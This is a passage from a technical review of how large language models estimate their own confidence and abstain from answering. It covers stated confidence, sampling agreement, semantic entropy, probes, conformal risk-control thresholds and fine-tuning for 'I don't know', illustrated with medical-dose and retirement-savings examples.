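Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause of this gap inside three families of small open models. As a model processes text, it produces lists of numbers called activations, which researchers can treat as positions in a space with thousands of dimensions. In one model, they found a direction that tracked how often the model got a question right, with a correlation of 0.80. They then compared the direction that separates high accuracy from low with the one that separates high stated confidence from low. Their measure, cosine similarity,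 is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

The similarity reached +0.26 when the model rated its confidence without solving the question, but fell as low as −0.63 when it also solved the question in the same response. Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and recommend asking for the answer and the confidence rating in separate runs.

Separating the two steps is probably not enough, since Kumaran did so and still got weak ratings. A rating made before the model has an answer can estimate whether the model is likely to get a child's dose right, but not whether the 5 ml it later recommends is correct.

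### Reasoning, size and the wording of the request

Studies of models trained to reason at length before answering seem to contradict each other. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six such models with versions that do not reason at length. The reasoning models had better-calibrated confidence in 33 of 36 comparisons. On general knowledge questions, for example, ECE fell from 0.129 for one model to 0.042 for its reasoning counterpart, while accuracy hardly changed. Calibration got worse when the researchers removed the passages in which a model explored alternatives or backtracked. (Their tables list identical results for two different reasoning models, which looks like a copying error. Leaving one of them out still gives 27 of 30.)

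In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that four reasoning models from around the start of 2025 often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. The models became more overconfident as the researchers increased the amount of reasoning.

Both results can be true because Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning with little or none, while Mei and colleagues compared longer reasoning with shorter. Extra reasoning may also correct the easier mistakes and leave those the model can argue for convincingly. GPT-5's results on ConfidenceBench fit this pattern. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 with low reasoning effort to 0.117 with standard effort, then worsened slightly to 0.121 with high effort.

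Results on numerical estimates are also mixed. In *QuantSightBench* (2026), more reasoning generally made forecast ranges better calibrated, though GPT-5.1 gained little. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) reports no consistent effect, and no model's 95% ranges contained the true value more than 44% of the time.

Model size explains some of the other differences. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), small models gave confidence ratings close to the maximum about 92% of the time, and their AUROC was between 0.527 and 0.683. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same family on ConfidenceBench and in Dai and Wang's tests. But size is a poor predictor across families. In Cacioli's tests, the open model GPT-oss-20B had an AUROC of 0.793, compared with 0.649 for OpenAI's flagship GPT-5.4.

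A rise in AUROC from one model to the next can also mislead, because the newer model may make fewer confident errors without getting better at recognising them. Cacioli tested this on questions that an older model had answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence. Gemma 4 31B correctly answered 83% of the questions Gemma 3 27B had missed, but was about as confident as the older model in its remaining wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered only 35% of those Opus 4.1 had missed, but its confidence in its remaining wrong answers was 8 points lower. Both newer models would give users fewer wrong answers, but only the Claude model became better at flagging the errors it still made.

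The way researchers ask for confidence can matter as much as the model. Gemma 4 31B had a respectable AUROC of 0.771 in Cacioli's tests, where it gave its answer and confidence together. Kumaran's tests used a harder version of the exam and asked for confidence separately, and over 98% of the model's numerical ratings were 100. The difference could come from the questions or from the way confidence was requested, and it isn't possible to tell which from these two studies.

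Cacioli also compared the 0–100 ratings with an earlier test that asked models whether to keep or withdraw each answer. Across the 20 models in both tests, the correlation between the two AUROCs was zero. Changing the numerical scale has a smaller effect. Dai and Wang got slightly more informative ratings from every model by asking for a number from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100.

The software that reads the confidence ratings can also distort the results. In the first version of Cacioli's study, the software found no rating in 980 of GPT-oss-120B's 1,500 answers and gave each a default value of 50. Excluding those answers raised the model's AUROC from 0.530 to 0.800. A developer therefore has to test stated confidence with the same prompt and software that the product will use.

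### Scores from probabilities and repeated answers

The other scores don't depend on the model describing its own confidence as a number, but most need more access or more computing.

| Score | Access needed | Extra computing per question | Labelled answers needed to build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | Very little | No |
| Answer log-probability | Probabilities of the generated words | Almost none | No |
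| P(True) | Probability of a single word | One short query | No |
| Agreement between samples | Text | Several full answers | No |
| Semantic entropy | Text, and ideally probabilities | Several full answers, plus comparisons between them | No |
| Probe | Internal activations | Almost none | Yes |

Answer log-probability uses the numbers that a model produces anyway. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns each a probability. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, but this penalises long answers, so developers usually average the logarithms over the *T* tokens of the answer:

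$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid \text{question}, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

The probability a model assigns to its answer measures how predictable the wording is, which is not quite the same as how likely the answer is to be true. A model may put most of its probability on one dose but split it among "5 ml", "5 millilitres" and "one teaspoon", so each wording looks doubtful.

Reasoning causes the opposite problem, because a model that has already written "so the dose must be 5 ml" will almost certainly answer 5 ml, even if the reasoning was wrong. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports that in models that answer questions about images, reasoning raised the probability of the final answer whether or not it was right. In the reasoning models Kumaran tested, stated confidence was a better guide to correctness than the answer probability in four of seven comparisons.

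P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced, avoids the problem of wording. The model takes the question and its own answer as input and classifies the answer as true or false. The score is the probability it assigns to "True". Since the same model produces and evaluates the answer, it can easily classify its own wrong answer as true. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), which tested Llama-3.3-70B on questions about tables, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.568, and stated confidence did even worse, at 0.522.

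The same study got 0.752 from agreement between five samples. To calculate agreement, a developer runs the same question *K* times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and finds the share of runs that produce the most common answer:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{runs that give the most common answer}}{K}$$

If seven of ten runs recommend 5 ml and three recommend 10 ml, the score for 5 ml is 0.7. The method needs only the model's text output, but ten runs take about ten times as much compute as one. The scores are also coarse when there are few runs.

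Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared agreement between samples with stated confidence on three open reasoning models and 17 sets of questions. Outside mathematics, agreement between two samples was usually a worse guide than one stated rating. Averaging agreement with stated confidence gave the best results. The table gives AUROC for four subjects close to medical and financial advice, though all the questions come from an exam.

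| | Stated confidence, 1 sample | Agreement, 8 samples | Both, 2 samples | Both, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.699 | 0.718 | 0.762 | 0.779 |
| Economics | 0.697 | 0.726 | 0.759 | 0.787 |
| Business | 0.792 | 0.763 | 0.843 | 0.861 |
| Law | 0.574 | 0.668 | 0.654 | 0.681 |

In health, economics and business, combining stated confidence with agreement between two samples worked better than agreement between eight, and used about a quarter of the compute. In law, stated confidence was such a weak signal that agreement alone did slightly better.

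Llama-3.3-70B is not a reasoning model, which probably explains why agreement was so much better than stated confidence for Llama and not here. When Del and colleagues ran one of their models with both short and extended reasoning, agreement was a much weaker signal after extended reasoning, while stated confidence stayed strong. They suggest that a model may already consider and discard several candidate answers in one long chain of reasoning, so repeated sampling reveals less.

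On very hard questions, neither may be good enough. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement, stated confidence and P(True) for GPT-4.1-mini on 50 graduate-level science questions. Agreement had the highest correlation with correctness, but it was only 0.31, while stated confidence had the best risk–coverage curve. With only 50 questions, these differences could be due to chance, but none of the three scores looked reliable enough to use alone.

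### Why entropy alone is not enough

Counting agreement is simple when every answer is a letter or a number, but it is harder with free text. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, handles this by comparing meanings. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes it, the method samples several answers and puts two of them in the same group if each logically implies the other, which a language model can check. It then adds up the probability *P(C)* of the answers in each group *C* and calculates the entropy, a measure of how spread out the groups are:

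$$-\sum_{C} P(C)\,\log P(C)$$

Suppose four of ten equally weighted samples are "5 ml", three are "5 millilitres" and three are "10 ml". Treating each wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 1.09. Grouping them by meaning gives two groups, with shares of 0.7 and 0.3, and lowers the entropy to 0.61. If all ten samples meant 5 ml, the entropy after grouping would be zero.

Zero entropy shows only that the model is consistent. If it has learned the wrong dose, it may give that dose every time, and further samples won't reveal the error.

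Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found many such cases. They tested four small open models on general knowledge, biomedical and medical questions. On the general knowledge questions, one model, Qwen3 4B, gave many wrong answers and many right ones with an entropy of zero, so no entropy threshold could separate them.

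To tell these answers apart, Phillips and colleagues added a probe. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input (researchers also call them hidden states) and predicts whether its answer will be right. In the simplest version, the developer records the activations *h* for a set of questions, marks the model's answers as right or wrong, and fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

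$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. Because the weights come from marked answers, the probe can learn that certain activations go with errors even when the model repeats those errors consistently.

Whether semantic entropy or the probe performed better depended on the model. On general knowledge questions, the AUROC for Llama 3.2 3B was 0.884 with semantic entropy and 0.813 with the probe. For Qwen3 4B, it was 0.844 with entropy and 0.888 with the probe. Combining the two usually gave a better risk–coverage curve than entropy alone.

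Combining entropy-based scores with the probe helped most when the limit on errors was strict. For Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, entropy-based scores alone could not bring selective risk below 15% unless the system abstained on nearly everything. Adding the probe lowered this floor. This failure may not show up in AUROC, which averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers, while meeting a strict limit depends only on the most confident answers.

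The combination did not reliably help semantic entropy meet its error targets on the medical questions, which were the hardest of the three sets. Phillips and colleagues think the probe becomes harder to calibrate when the model is often wrong. They tested only short answers from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may make fewer consistent errors, or different ones.

### What a probe can miss

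A probe can find information that is missing from a model's stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) compared confidence scores for Gemma 3 4B on general knowledge questions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for the entropy of the model's first word. Probes scored between 0.619 and 0.837 depending on which layer and which word they used, so a developer has to choose both using data kept separate from the final test.

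Larger models don't necessarily give better results. In Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran's probe for correctness levelled off at about 0.66, no better than stated confidence and answer probabilities combined. A probe at the same point predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later abstain.

A probe may succeed partly by recognising hard questions. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), activations from early in the model's reasoning added little predictive value to a measure of question difficulty when the test compared answers to different questions, but they still helped to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. A probe that relies mainly on difficulty can lower the error rate, but it will abstain too often on hard questions that the model would get right and miss mistakes on easy ones.

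Probes also detect some kinds of error less well than others. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) counts a failure as missed when the probe rates a wrong answer as at least 50% likely to be right. The probe missed failures more often when they came from a gap in the model's abilities than when they were near misses. This is a problem for medical and financial chatbots, which most need to abstain on questions beyond their abilities.

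Different ways of measuring a model's internal confidence can also give different results for the same text. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) estimated confidence at each step of a model's reasoning from its activations, its token probabilities and the consistency of repeated samples. The open model QwQ-32B was 87% accurate on a set of olympiad mathematics problems but 11% accurate on a set of expert questions. Its average confidence was about 19 points lower on the expert questions when estimated from token probabilities, but only 9 points lower when estimated from samples and 7 from activations. These averages describe the reasoning steps, not the final answer, so they need not match accuracy. But with any of the three estimates, a threshold tuned on the mathematics problems would probably let through far too many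 wrong answers to the expert questions.

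## Setting a threshold with a statistical guarantee

A threshold tuned on one sample of labelled questions may let through more errors on the next. Conformal methods allow for this by making the threshold slightly stricter than the labelled questions seem to require. They guarantee that an error rate stays below a limit the developer chooses. The guarantee holds for any model and any confidence score, although a poor score leads to more abstention.

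Researchers call the labelled questions the calibration set. The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration questions and a new question together would not change their joint distribution. Questions drawn at random from the same source satisfy this assumption.

### Turning a set of answers into an abstention

Split conformal prediction is easiest to follow with multiple-choice questions. It produces a set of answers that should contain the right one. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, describe the general recipe. With 200 calibration questions and a 10% limit on sets that miss the right answer, it goes like this:

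1. For each calibration question, the developer records one minus the probability that the model gives to the correct option. A low score means that the model favoured the right answer.
2. The developer sorts the scores and takes number ⌈(1 − α)(*n* + 1)⌉ from the bottom as the cutoff, where *n* is the number of calibration questions, α is the limit, and the brackets mean rounding up. Since 0.9 × 201 is 180.9, the cutoff is the 181st smallest score.
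3. For a new question, the system scores every option in the same way and keeps those at or below the cutoff.

If the questions are exchangeable, the score of the new question's correct option is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking. The probability that it falls at or below the cutoff is therefore at least 181/201, or just over 90%. Using the 180th score as the cutoff would guarantee only 89.6%.

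Suppose the 181st score is 0.85, so the set includes every option with a probability of at least 15%. A user asks how much syrup to give a child, and the model puts 55% on 5 ml, 30% on 10 ml, 10% on 2.5 ml and 5% on 15 ml. The set contains both 5 ml and 10 ml, so the system abstains, but the set is still useful to a pharmacist because it narrows the uncertainty to two doses. If the model had put 92% on 5 ml, the set would contain only that answer and the system would give it. The system also abstains if the set is empty, which can happen when no option reaches 15%.

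*Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management* (2025) gives the same proof for a method that also tunes its thresholds with reinforcement learning. The medical benchmark MedAbstain also uses conformal sets. Developers must tune on questions separate from the calibration set, because the counting argument fails if they adjust the method after looking at the calibration scores.

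The 10% limit applies to all questions, including those on which the system abstains. A set containing only a wrong answer misses the right answer, so at most 10% of all questions receive a wrong answer. But if the system gives a single answer to only 40% of questions, up to a quarter of the answers users see could be wrong.

### Limiting wrong answers in free text

Open-ended questions have no list of options to score, and collecting sampled answers into a set helps only if one of them is right. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues developed, can set a threshold without building a set of answers. It limits an average loss, which for abstention is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct answer or an abstention.

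Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, applied this to language models. Their system uses the lowest threshold at which

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \;\leq\; \alpha$$

where *k* is the number of calibration questions that it both answers and gets wrong. The extra 1 in the numerator treats the new question as if it were another error. With 500 calibration questions and a 5% limit, *k* + 1 can be at most 25, so the system may get at most 24 wrong. In effect, the developer starts with a threshold so high that the system answers nothing, then lowers it and stops just before the 25th error.

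The proof again relies on shuffling. If the model answers at most 25 of the 501 questions incorrectly, the chance that the new question is one of them is at most 25/501, just under 5%.

This is a limit on the joint error, the share of all questions that are both answered and wrong. It equals coverage multiplied by selective risk:

| Questions answered, out of 500 | Wrong answers | Joint error | Selective risk |
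|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 24 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 200 | 24 | 4.8% | 12% |
| 100 | 24 | 4.8% | 24% |

A parent who has been told what dose to give needs to know the selective risk. Xu and colleagues likewise argue that, because anyone can see whether the system has answered, the useful figure is the chance that an answer it gives is right.

The joint error is easier to control than selective risk because raising the threshold can never increase it, and the proof depends on this. If a system gives ten answers, one of them wrong, and a higher threshold removes five right ones, its selective risk rises from 10% to 20%. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that because selective risk can rise in this way, Geifman and El-Yaniv's earlier method, which searches for a threshold by repeated halving, may fail to find one that meets the limit.

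They tested their own method on Gemini Pro. The model gave its most likely answer and ten random ones, then estimated how many of the ten agreed with the first. They used this "expected match count" as the confidence score and compared it with the answer's log-probability. The questions came from TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz with short answers, and Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when somebody could have visited a place. The table gives results for the largest calibration sets, with selective risk calculated from the other two rates.

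| Questions and limit | Confidence score | Joint error | Abstention | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Expected match count | 3.5% | 33% | 5% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Log-probability | 3.8% | 61% | 10% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Expected match count | 7.1% | 65% | 20% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Log-probability | 6.2% | 54% | 14% |
| TriviaQA, 20% | Expected match count | 14.2% | 12% | 16% |

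Every joint error is within its limit. On the puzzles, where answers were often long, counting matches allowed the system to answer far more questions than log-probability did. On TriviaQA, the system abstained on two thirds of the questions under the stricter 10% limit, yet about 20% of its remaining answers were wrong, roughly the same error rate as when it answered nearly everything. The exact rate is uncertain because the system answered only about 70 of the 200 test questions, but a system can clearly meet a joint limit just by answering fewer questions.

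The formula also sets a minimum size for the calibration set. A 5% limit needs at least 19 questions, because 1/(*n* + 1) must be at most 5% even when there are no errors. With 10 or 15 calibration questions, the system abstained on every puzzle. When the threshold was chosen from 10 questions without the extra 1, the system did answer, but the joint error averaged 7.9%.

### Limiting errors among the answers given

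Several methods from 2026 limit selective risk directly. In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) count how many answers pass each possible threshold and how many of those are wrong. For each threshold, they then calculate an upper confidence bound, the highest true error rate reasonably consistent with those counts. The system uses the threshold that allows the most answers while keeping this bound below the risk limit.

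If 24 of 200 answers are wrong, the observed error rate is 12%. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which is exact for counts of right and wrong answers, is about 16.5% at 95% confidence. The simpler Hoeffding bound adds a fixed margin to the observed rate,

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2 \times 200}} \approx 0.087$$

and comes to almost 21%. To certify a limit of 5% with 200 answers, the Clopper–Pearson bound allows only four errors, compared with the 24 that the joint limit allowed. A developer with no errors at all would still need at least 59 answers.

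These figures are for one threshold that the developer fixed in advance. Someone who tries hundreds of thresholds will probably find one that passes by luck. Dong and Shinnou's theorem corrects for this by dividing the permitted chance of failure by the number of thresholds. In their experiments, they skip the division and keep the most generous threshold that passes, so the results below come from a looser rule than the theorem covers.

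They tested seven open models on 100 random splits of the data, with semantic entropy as the confidence score. The table gives results for a 5% limit with the Clopper–Pearson bound. CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning.

| Model and questions | Error rate without abstention | Questions answered | Selective risk | Splits with no valid threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, TriviaQA | 9% | 62% | 4.0% | 0 |
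| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 12% | 72% | 4.2% | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 27% | 39% | 4.1% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, CommonsenseQA | about 24% | 18% | 4.0% | 34 |
| Vicuna-13B, CommonsenseQA | 35% | 4% | 5.5% | 86 |

When the model was good enough, the method met the limit and still let the model answer many questions. For Vicuna-13B, it usually found no threshold that would work. The few splits that did produce a threshold exceeded the limit on average, probably because many of them had passed by luck.

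Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tests multiple thresholds more strictly. The procedure starts with the highest threshold and works down, stopping at the first failure, so it never accepts a lower threshold that would have passed by chance. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and error limit, with limits of up to 20%. Only 51 to 80 of them, depending on the type of bound, produced a certified threshold. In the main test, the error rate stayed within the limit for every certified threshold. When Kotte pooled five random splits, it exceeded the limit for only one certified threshold per type of bound.

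Xu and colleagues fix the coverage first and then calculate how reliable the answers must be. Suppose *c* of *n* calibration answers are right, the system has coverage *p*, and it keeps at least a share *s* of the right answers. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{answered}) \;\geq\; \frac{s}{p + \frac{1}{n+1}} \cdot \frac{c}{n}$$

If a model gets 120 of 200 answers right, and the system has 50% coverage and keeps 75% of the right answers, the bound is about 89%. The weakness is that the proof treats the measured accuracy, *c*/*n*, as the model's true accuracy. A model that scores 60% on 200 questions could easily have a true accuracy of 55%, which would lower the bound to about 82%.

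The paper's main practical contribution is a new confidence score, based on how a model's activations change from layer to layer. For the small model Gemma-3-4B, the score had an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.86 on six sets of questions, better than the eight other scores tested. Even so, only 75% of the answers given were right on average, which would be dangerous in a chatbot that gives dosing advice.

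| Method | What it limits | Strength of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | Sets that miss the right answer, as a share of all questions | Holds on average over possible calibration sets |
| Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues | Questions both answered and wrong, as a share of all questions | Holds on average over possible calibration sets |
| Dong and Shinnou | Errors among the answers given | Holds with a probability that the developer chooses |
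| Kotte | Errors among the answers given, including partial errors | Holds with a probability that the developer chooses |
| Xu and colleagues | Errors among the answers given, at a chosen coverage | Depends on the measured accuracy being exact |

A guarantee that holds only on average across calibration sets can fail for a hospital that has just one. If that set happens to contain unusually easy questions, the threshold will be too low for as long as the hospital uses it. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also tested versions of their joint limit that hold with high probability. With a large calibration set, the best of these abstained about as often as the version that holds on average.

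### How much abstention is unavoidable

Kotte's low success rate has a simple cause: most of the models were wrong far more often than the limit allowed. A short calculation gives the least that any system must abstain. Suppose the model would get a share μ of all questions wrong, the limit on selective risk is α, and coverage is *p*. Each wrong answer falls on a question that the system either answers or leaves unanswered. The answered ones can contribute at most α*p* errors. The unanswered ones can contribute at most 1 − *p*, which happens if every withheld answer was wrong. So

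$$\mu \;\leq\; \alpha p + (1-p)$$

and rearranging gives

$$\text{abstention rate} = 1-p \;\geq\; \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

If a model gets 30% of questions wrong and at most 5% of the answers it gives may be wrong, it must abstain on at least 0.25/0.95, or about 26%, of questions. Out of 1,000 questions, it could give all 700 right answers and about 37 wrong ones, and abstain on the other 263 or so. A joint limit, which caps wrong answers at 5% of all questions, has a similar minimum of 25%.

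No confidence score or statistical bound can lower this minimum, and a system reaches it only if every answer it withholds is wrong. Real systems abstain much more. Llama-3.1-8B had a 27% error rate on CommonsenseQA, so meeting a 5% limit would require abstaining on at least 23% of the questions. With Dong and Shinnou's threshold, the model abstained on 61% and withheld about 49% of the answers it would have got right, close to the 52% in Yona and colleagues' simulation.

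A developer can estimate the minimum from a few hundred marked answers before building anything else. In Kotte's tests, five open models got an average of 80% of the questions wrong in Natural Questions, a dataset of questions that people typed into Google. At that error rate, a model with a 10% limit must abstain on at least 78% of questions, and only a better model can lower that minimum. If the minimum is more than users would tolerate, there is no point in collecting a larger calibration set.

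A system can withhold part of a long answer instead of abstaining entirely. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes two related earlier methods. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) remove claims from an answer until what remains is factual with a guaranteed probability. Quach and colleagues (2023) return a set of whole answers that has a guaranteed probability of containing an acceptable one.

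Suppose the 56-year-old asks how to withdraw retirement savings. A draft might explain that withdrawals count as income, that savings in the last employer's 401(k) plan are exempt from the penalty, that savings in an individual retirement account usually aren't, and that this plan allows withdrawals in instalments. If the last claim is doubtful, the system can delete it and keep three useful facts.

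Deleting claims can also do harm. If the system removed the claim about individual retirement accounts, everything left would be true, but a reader who had moved the money into such an account might wrongly expect to pay no penalty. Xu and colleagues similarly object that answers can pass such tests and still be incomplete or misleading. A medical or financial system would need a rule that keeps some claims together, so that it never states an exemption without its exceptions.

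### When the labels are wrong

Every conformal method requires calibration answers graded for correctness. If the grading is too lenient, the method will certify a threshold that allows too many errors.

Liu and colleagues measured this for systems that turn a plain question into a database query. Graders usually run the query on one sample database and check whether it returns the same result as a reference query. A query that means something different can still pass this check. For example, a search for customers over 60 and a search for customers aged 60 or over return the same list if nobody in the database is exactly 60.

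Liu and colleagues used this kind of marking to set a 10% limit on joint error for several models. Two experts then judged the answers of two of these models without seeing the automatic marks. By their judgment, one model answered 20.0% of all questions wrongly and the other 17.2%. Because these figures don't count abstentions as errors, the error rates among the answers given must have been higher.

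Stricter automatic marking did not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues also ran each query on several databases and required the results to match on all of them. The experts still judged 15% to 18% of the accepted answers wrong, and found only about 37% of the rejected ones wrong. Many of the other rejections came from ambiguous questions or faulty reference queries. Liu and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of the questions had a faulty reference query.

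Studies differ just as much in how they mark ordinary questions. On TriviaQA, Kotte counted an answer as right only if it exactly matched a reference answer, and five open models had an average error rate of 44%. Dong and Shinnou accepted any answer that was similar enough to the reference, and their seven models had error rates between 9% and 17%. Three of the models appear in both studies. The marking rule probably explains most of the gap, though prompts may explain some of it. If at most 10% of the answers a model gives may be wrong, a model with Kotte's average error rate must abstain on at least 38% of questions, while the minimum for every model in the other study is 8% or less.

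Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, which is to check a sample by hand and add an allowance for marking errors. For the puzzles, they had a language model rate how similar each answer was to the reference. They checked 100 of these judgments and set the cut-off for a match so that only four wrong answers passed as right. By the same formula as before, the true error rate should be at most 5 percentage points above the measured one, so a 5% limit on measured errors means a 10% limit on true errors. On TriviaQA, a simpler rule made no mistakes in 100 answers, so the allowance was one percentage point.

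In medicine, someone must decide what counts as a correct answer before a threshold can be set. If the reference answer comes from an old guideline, the old dose will count as correct, and a similarity metric could easily score 5 ml and 50 ml as nearly the same answer.

### When the questions change

Exchangeability is hard to maintain outside a laboratory. Exam questions are a poor calibration set for messages from worried parents, and last year's tax questions may be a poor set for this year's rules. Kotte tested this by setting thresholds on one dataset and applying them to another, with a 10% error limit. The thresholds failed to meet the limit in 14 of 16 transfers. In every case the model was wrong on at least 40% of the new questions, so it would have had to abstain heavily to meet the limit even with a perfect confidence score.

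Adjusting the threshold after each answer did no better in Kotte's tests. However, the update rule printed in the paper lowers the threshold after an error, which would make the system answer more often, so the result is weak evidence against adaptive methods in general.

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) presents ExAUL, an adaptive method that needs no calibration set. It learns from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each answer. The system keeps a weight for each of 1,000 possible thresholds. For each question, it picks a threshold at random, favouring those with higher weights. If the confidence score reaches that threshold, the system answers and receives feedback. It then lowers the weights of thresholds that would have led to a bad result.

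One piece of feedback applies to many thresholds. If an answer has a score of 0.80 and turns out to be wrong, every threshold up to 0.80 would have let it through, so the system can update all of them. This makes learning much faster. On Natural Questions with a 20% limit, GPT-5.4 with ExAUL had a selective risk of 18.1% after 30,000 questions, compared with 24.6% for a version of the method that updated only the chosen threshold.

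The costs that ExAUL uses amount to Chow's rule, with the cost of an abstention set at

$$c = \alpha + \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where *T* is the planned number of questions. With a 10% limit and 30,000 questions, *c* is 0.106.

Lee and colleagues prove that any amount by which selective risk exceeds the limit shrinks towards zero as the number of questions grows, even if an opponent chooses the questions, provided that the system does not end up abstaining on nearly all of them. This convergence can be very slow. With a 10% limit and half the questions answered, their formula guarantees with 95% probability only that selective risk is below about 24% after 30,000 questions and about 11.4% after three million. The measured results are much better than these worst cases.

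Kotte proves that if questions can change in any way, no system that learns only from feedback on the answers it gives can guarantee to stay within its error limit at every moment, unless it never answers. While a system abstains, it gets no information about whether it would have been right, so its next answer could always start a run of errors. ExAUL avoids this problem by allowing the system to exceed its limit temporarily. After a sudden change, some users receive too many wrong answers while the system learns.

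Lee and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on four sequences of 30,000 questions that switched between a general dataset, either Natural Questions or TriviaQA, and MedQA, which contains questions from US medical licensing exams. Two sequences switched in each direction. The limit was 10% in the sequences with Natural Questions and 5% in those with TriviaQA, and selective risk stayed close to it in all four. Abstention increased after the switch to medical questions, but they plot the increase without giving a number, so it is unclear how many more questions the model declined to answer.

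This result is encouraging, but it does not show that a threshold learned on general questions works on medical ones, because ExAUL kept receiving feedback after the switch and learned a new threshold from it. The feedback was also unusually good because it came from a smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, that could see the reference answers. Its marks agreed with human judgments on about 92% of a sample from Natural Questions. By contrast, a parent usually can't tell whether a suggested dose was right and may give a thumbs-up to a wrong answer that sounds helpful.

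Random marking errors of this kind did limited damage. When Lee and colleagues marked a fifth of the wrong answers as right on Natural Questions, with a 20% limit, selective risk rose from 18.1% to 19.5% for GPT-5.4 and from 19.9% to 22.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. But patients would not make mistakes at random. They would probably approve the same plausible errors repeatedly, and the system would learn to keep giving those answers.

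Tied confidence scores are a problem for ExAUL too. On Natural Questions, 44.5% of GPT-5.4's answers had the highest possible score for agreement between samples, and 14.8% of those were wrong. An error limit below 14.8% therefore tends to make the system abstain on everything.

Like any limit on the average error rate, the one in ExAUL allows much higher error rates on some kinds of question than on others. Lee and colleagues mixed Natural Questions with the easier TriviaQA and set a 10% limit for the whole sequence. GPT-5.4's overall selective risk was 7.0% when a fifth of the questions came from Natural Questions, and rose to 13.8% when four fifths did. Across the mixtures and models, selective risk was 16% to 21% on Natural Questions and 5% to 7% on TriviaQA.

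A separate limit for each kind of question would take a lot of checking. To certify a 5% limit for children's doses alone at 95% confidence, a clinician would have to check at least 59 dose answers and find no errors, or 200 and find no more than four.

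## Training the model to say it does not know

A confidence threshold filters a model's answers without changing the model. Developers can instead retrain the model to write "I don't know" itself. The retrained model needs no separate confidence score, but this method doesn't guarantee a limit on the error rate, and making the model more or less cautious usually means training it again.

### Fine-tuning on the model's own mistakes

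Early methods mostly used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example replies. They share four steps:

1. Ask the model thousands of questions with known answers, once or several times each.
2. Compare its answers with the reference answers and mark each question as known or unknown.
3. Write a new target reply for each question, usually an answer if the model knows it and an admission of ignorance if it doesn't.
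4. Retrain the model to reproduce these targets.

The labels are specific to each model, so the same question about a drug interaction might be labeled "known" for a large model and "unknown" for a small one.

The methods differ mainly in how they treat questions that the model gets right only some of the time. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) asks the model each question once. It keeps the correct answer in the training target even when the model got it wrong, and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure". *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) asks each question ten times and compares several ways of writing the targets. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces Idk-SFT ("I don't know" supervised fine-tuning), which also asks ten times but sets a much stricter standard for knowing the answer. The table shows how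 each method would treat a question that the model gets right in six of ten attempts.

| Method | When the model counts as knowing the answer | New target |
|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | Its single answer is right | The right answer, then "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on luck |
| Alignment for Honesty, "absolute" version | At least one answer in ten is right | The right answer |
| Alignment for Honesty, "multisample" version | Each attempt counts separately | Six examples with the right answer and four with an abstention |
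| Idk-SFT | All ten answers are right | An abstention |

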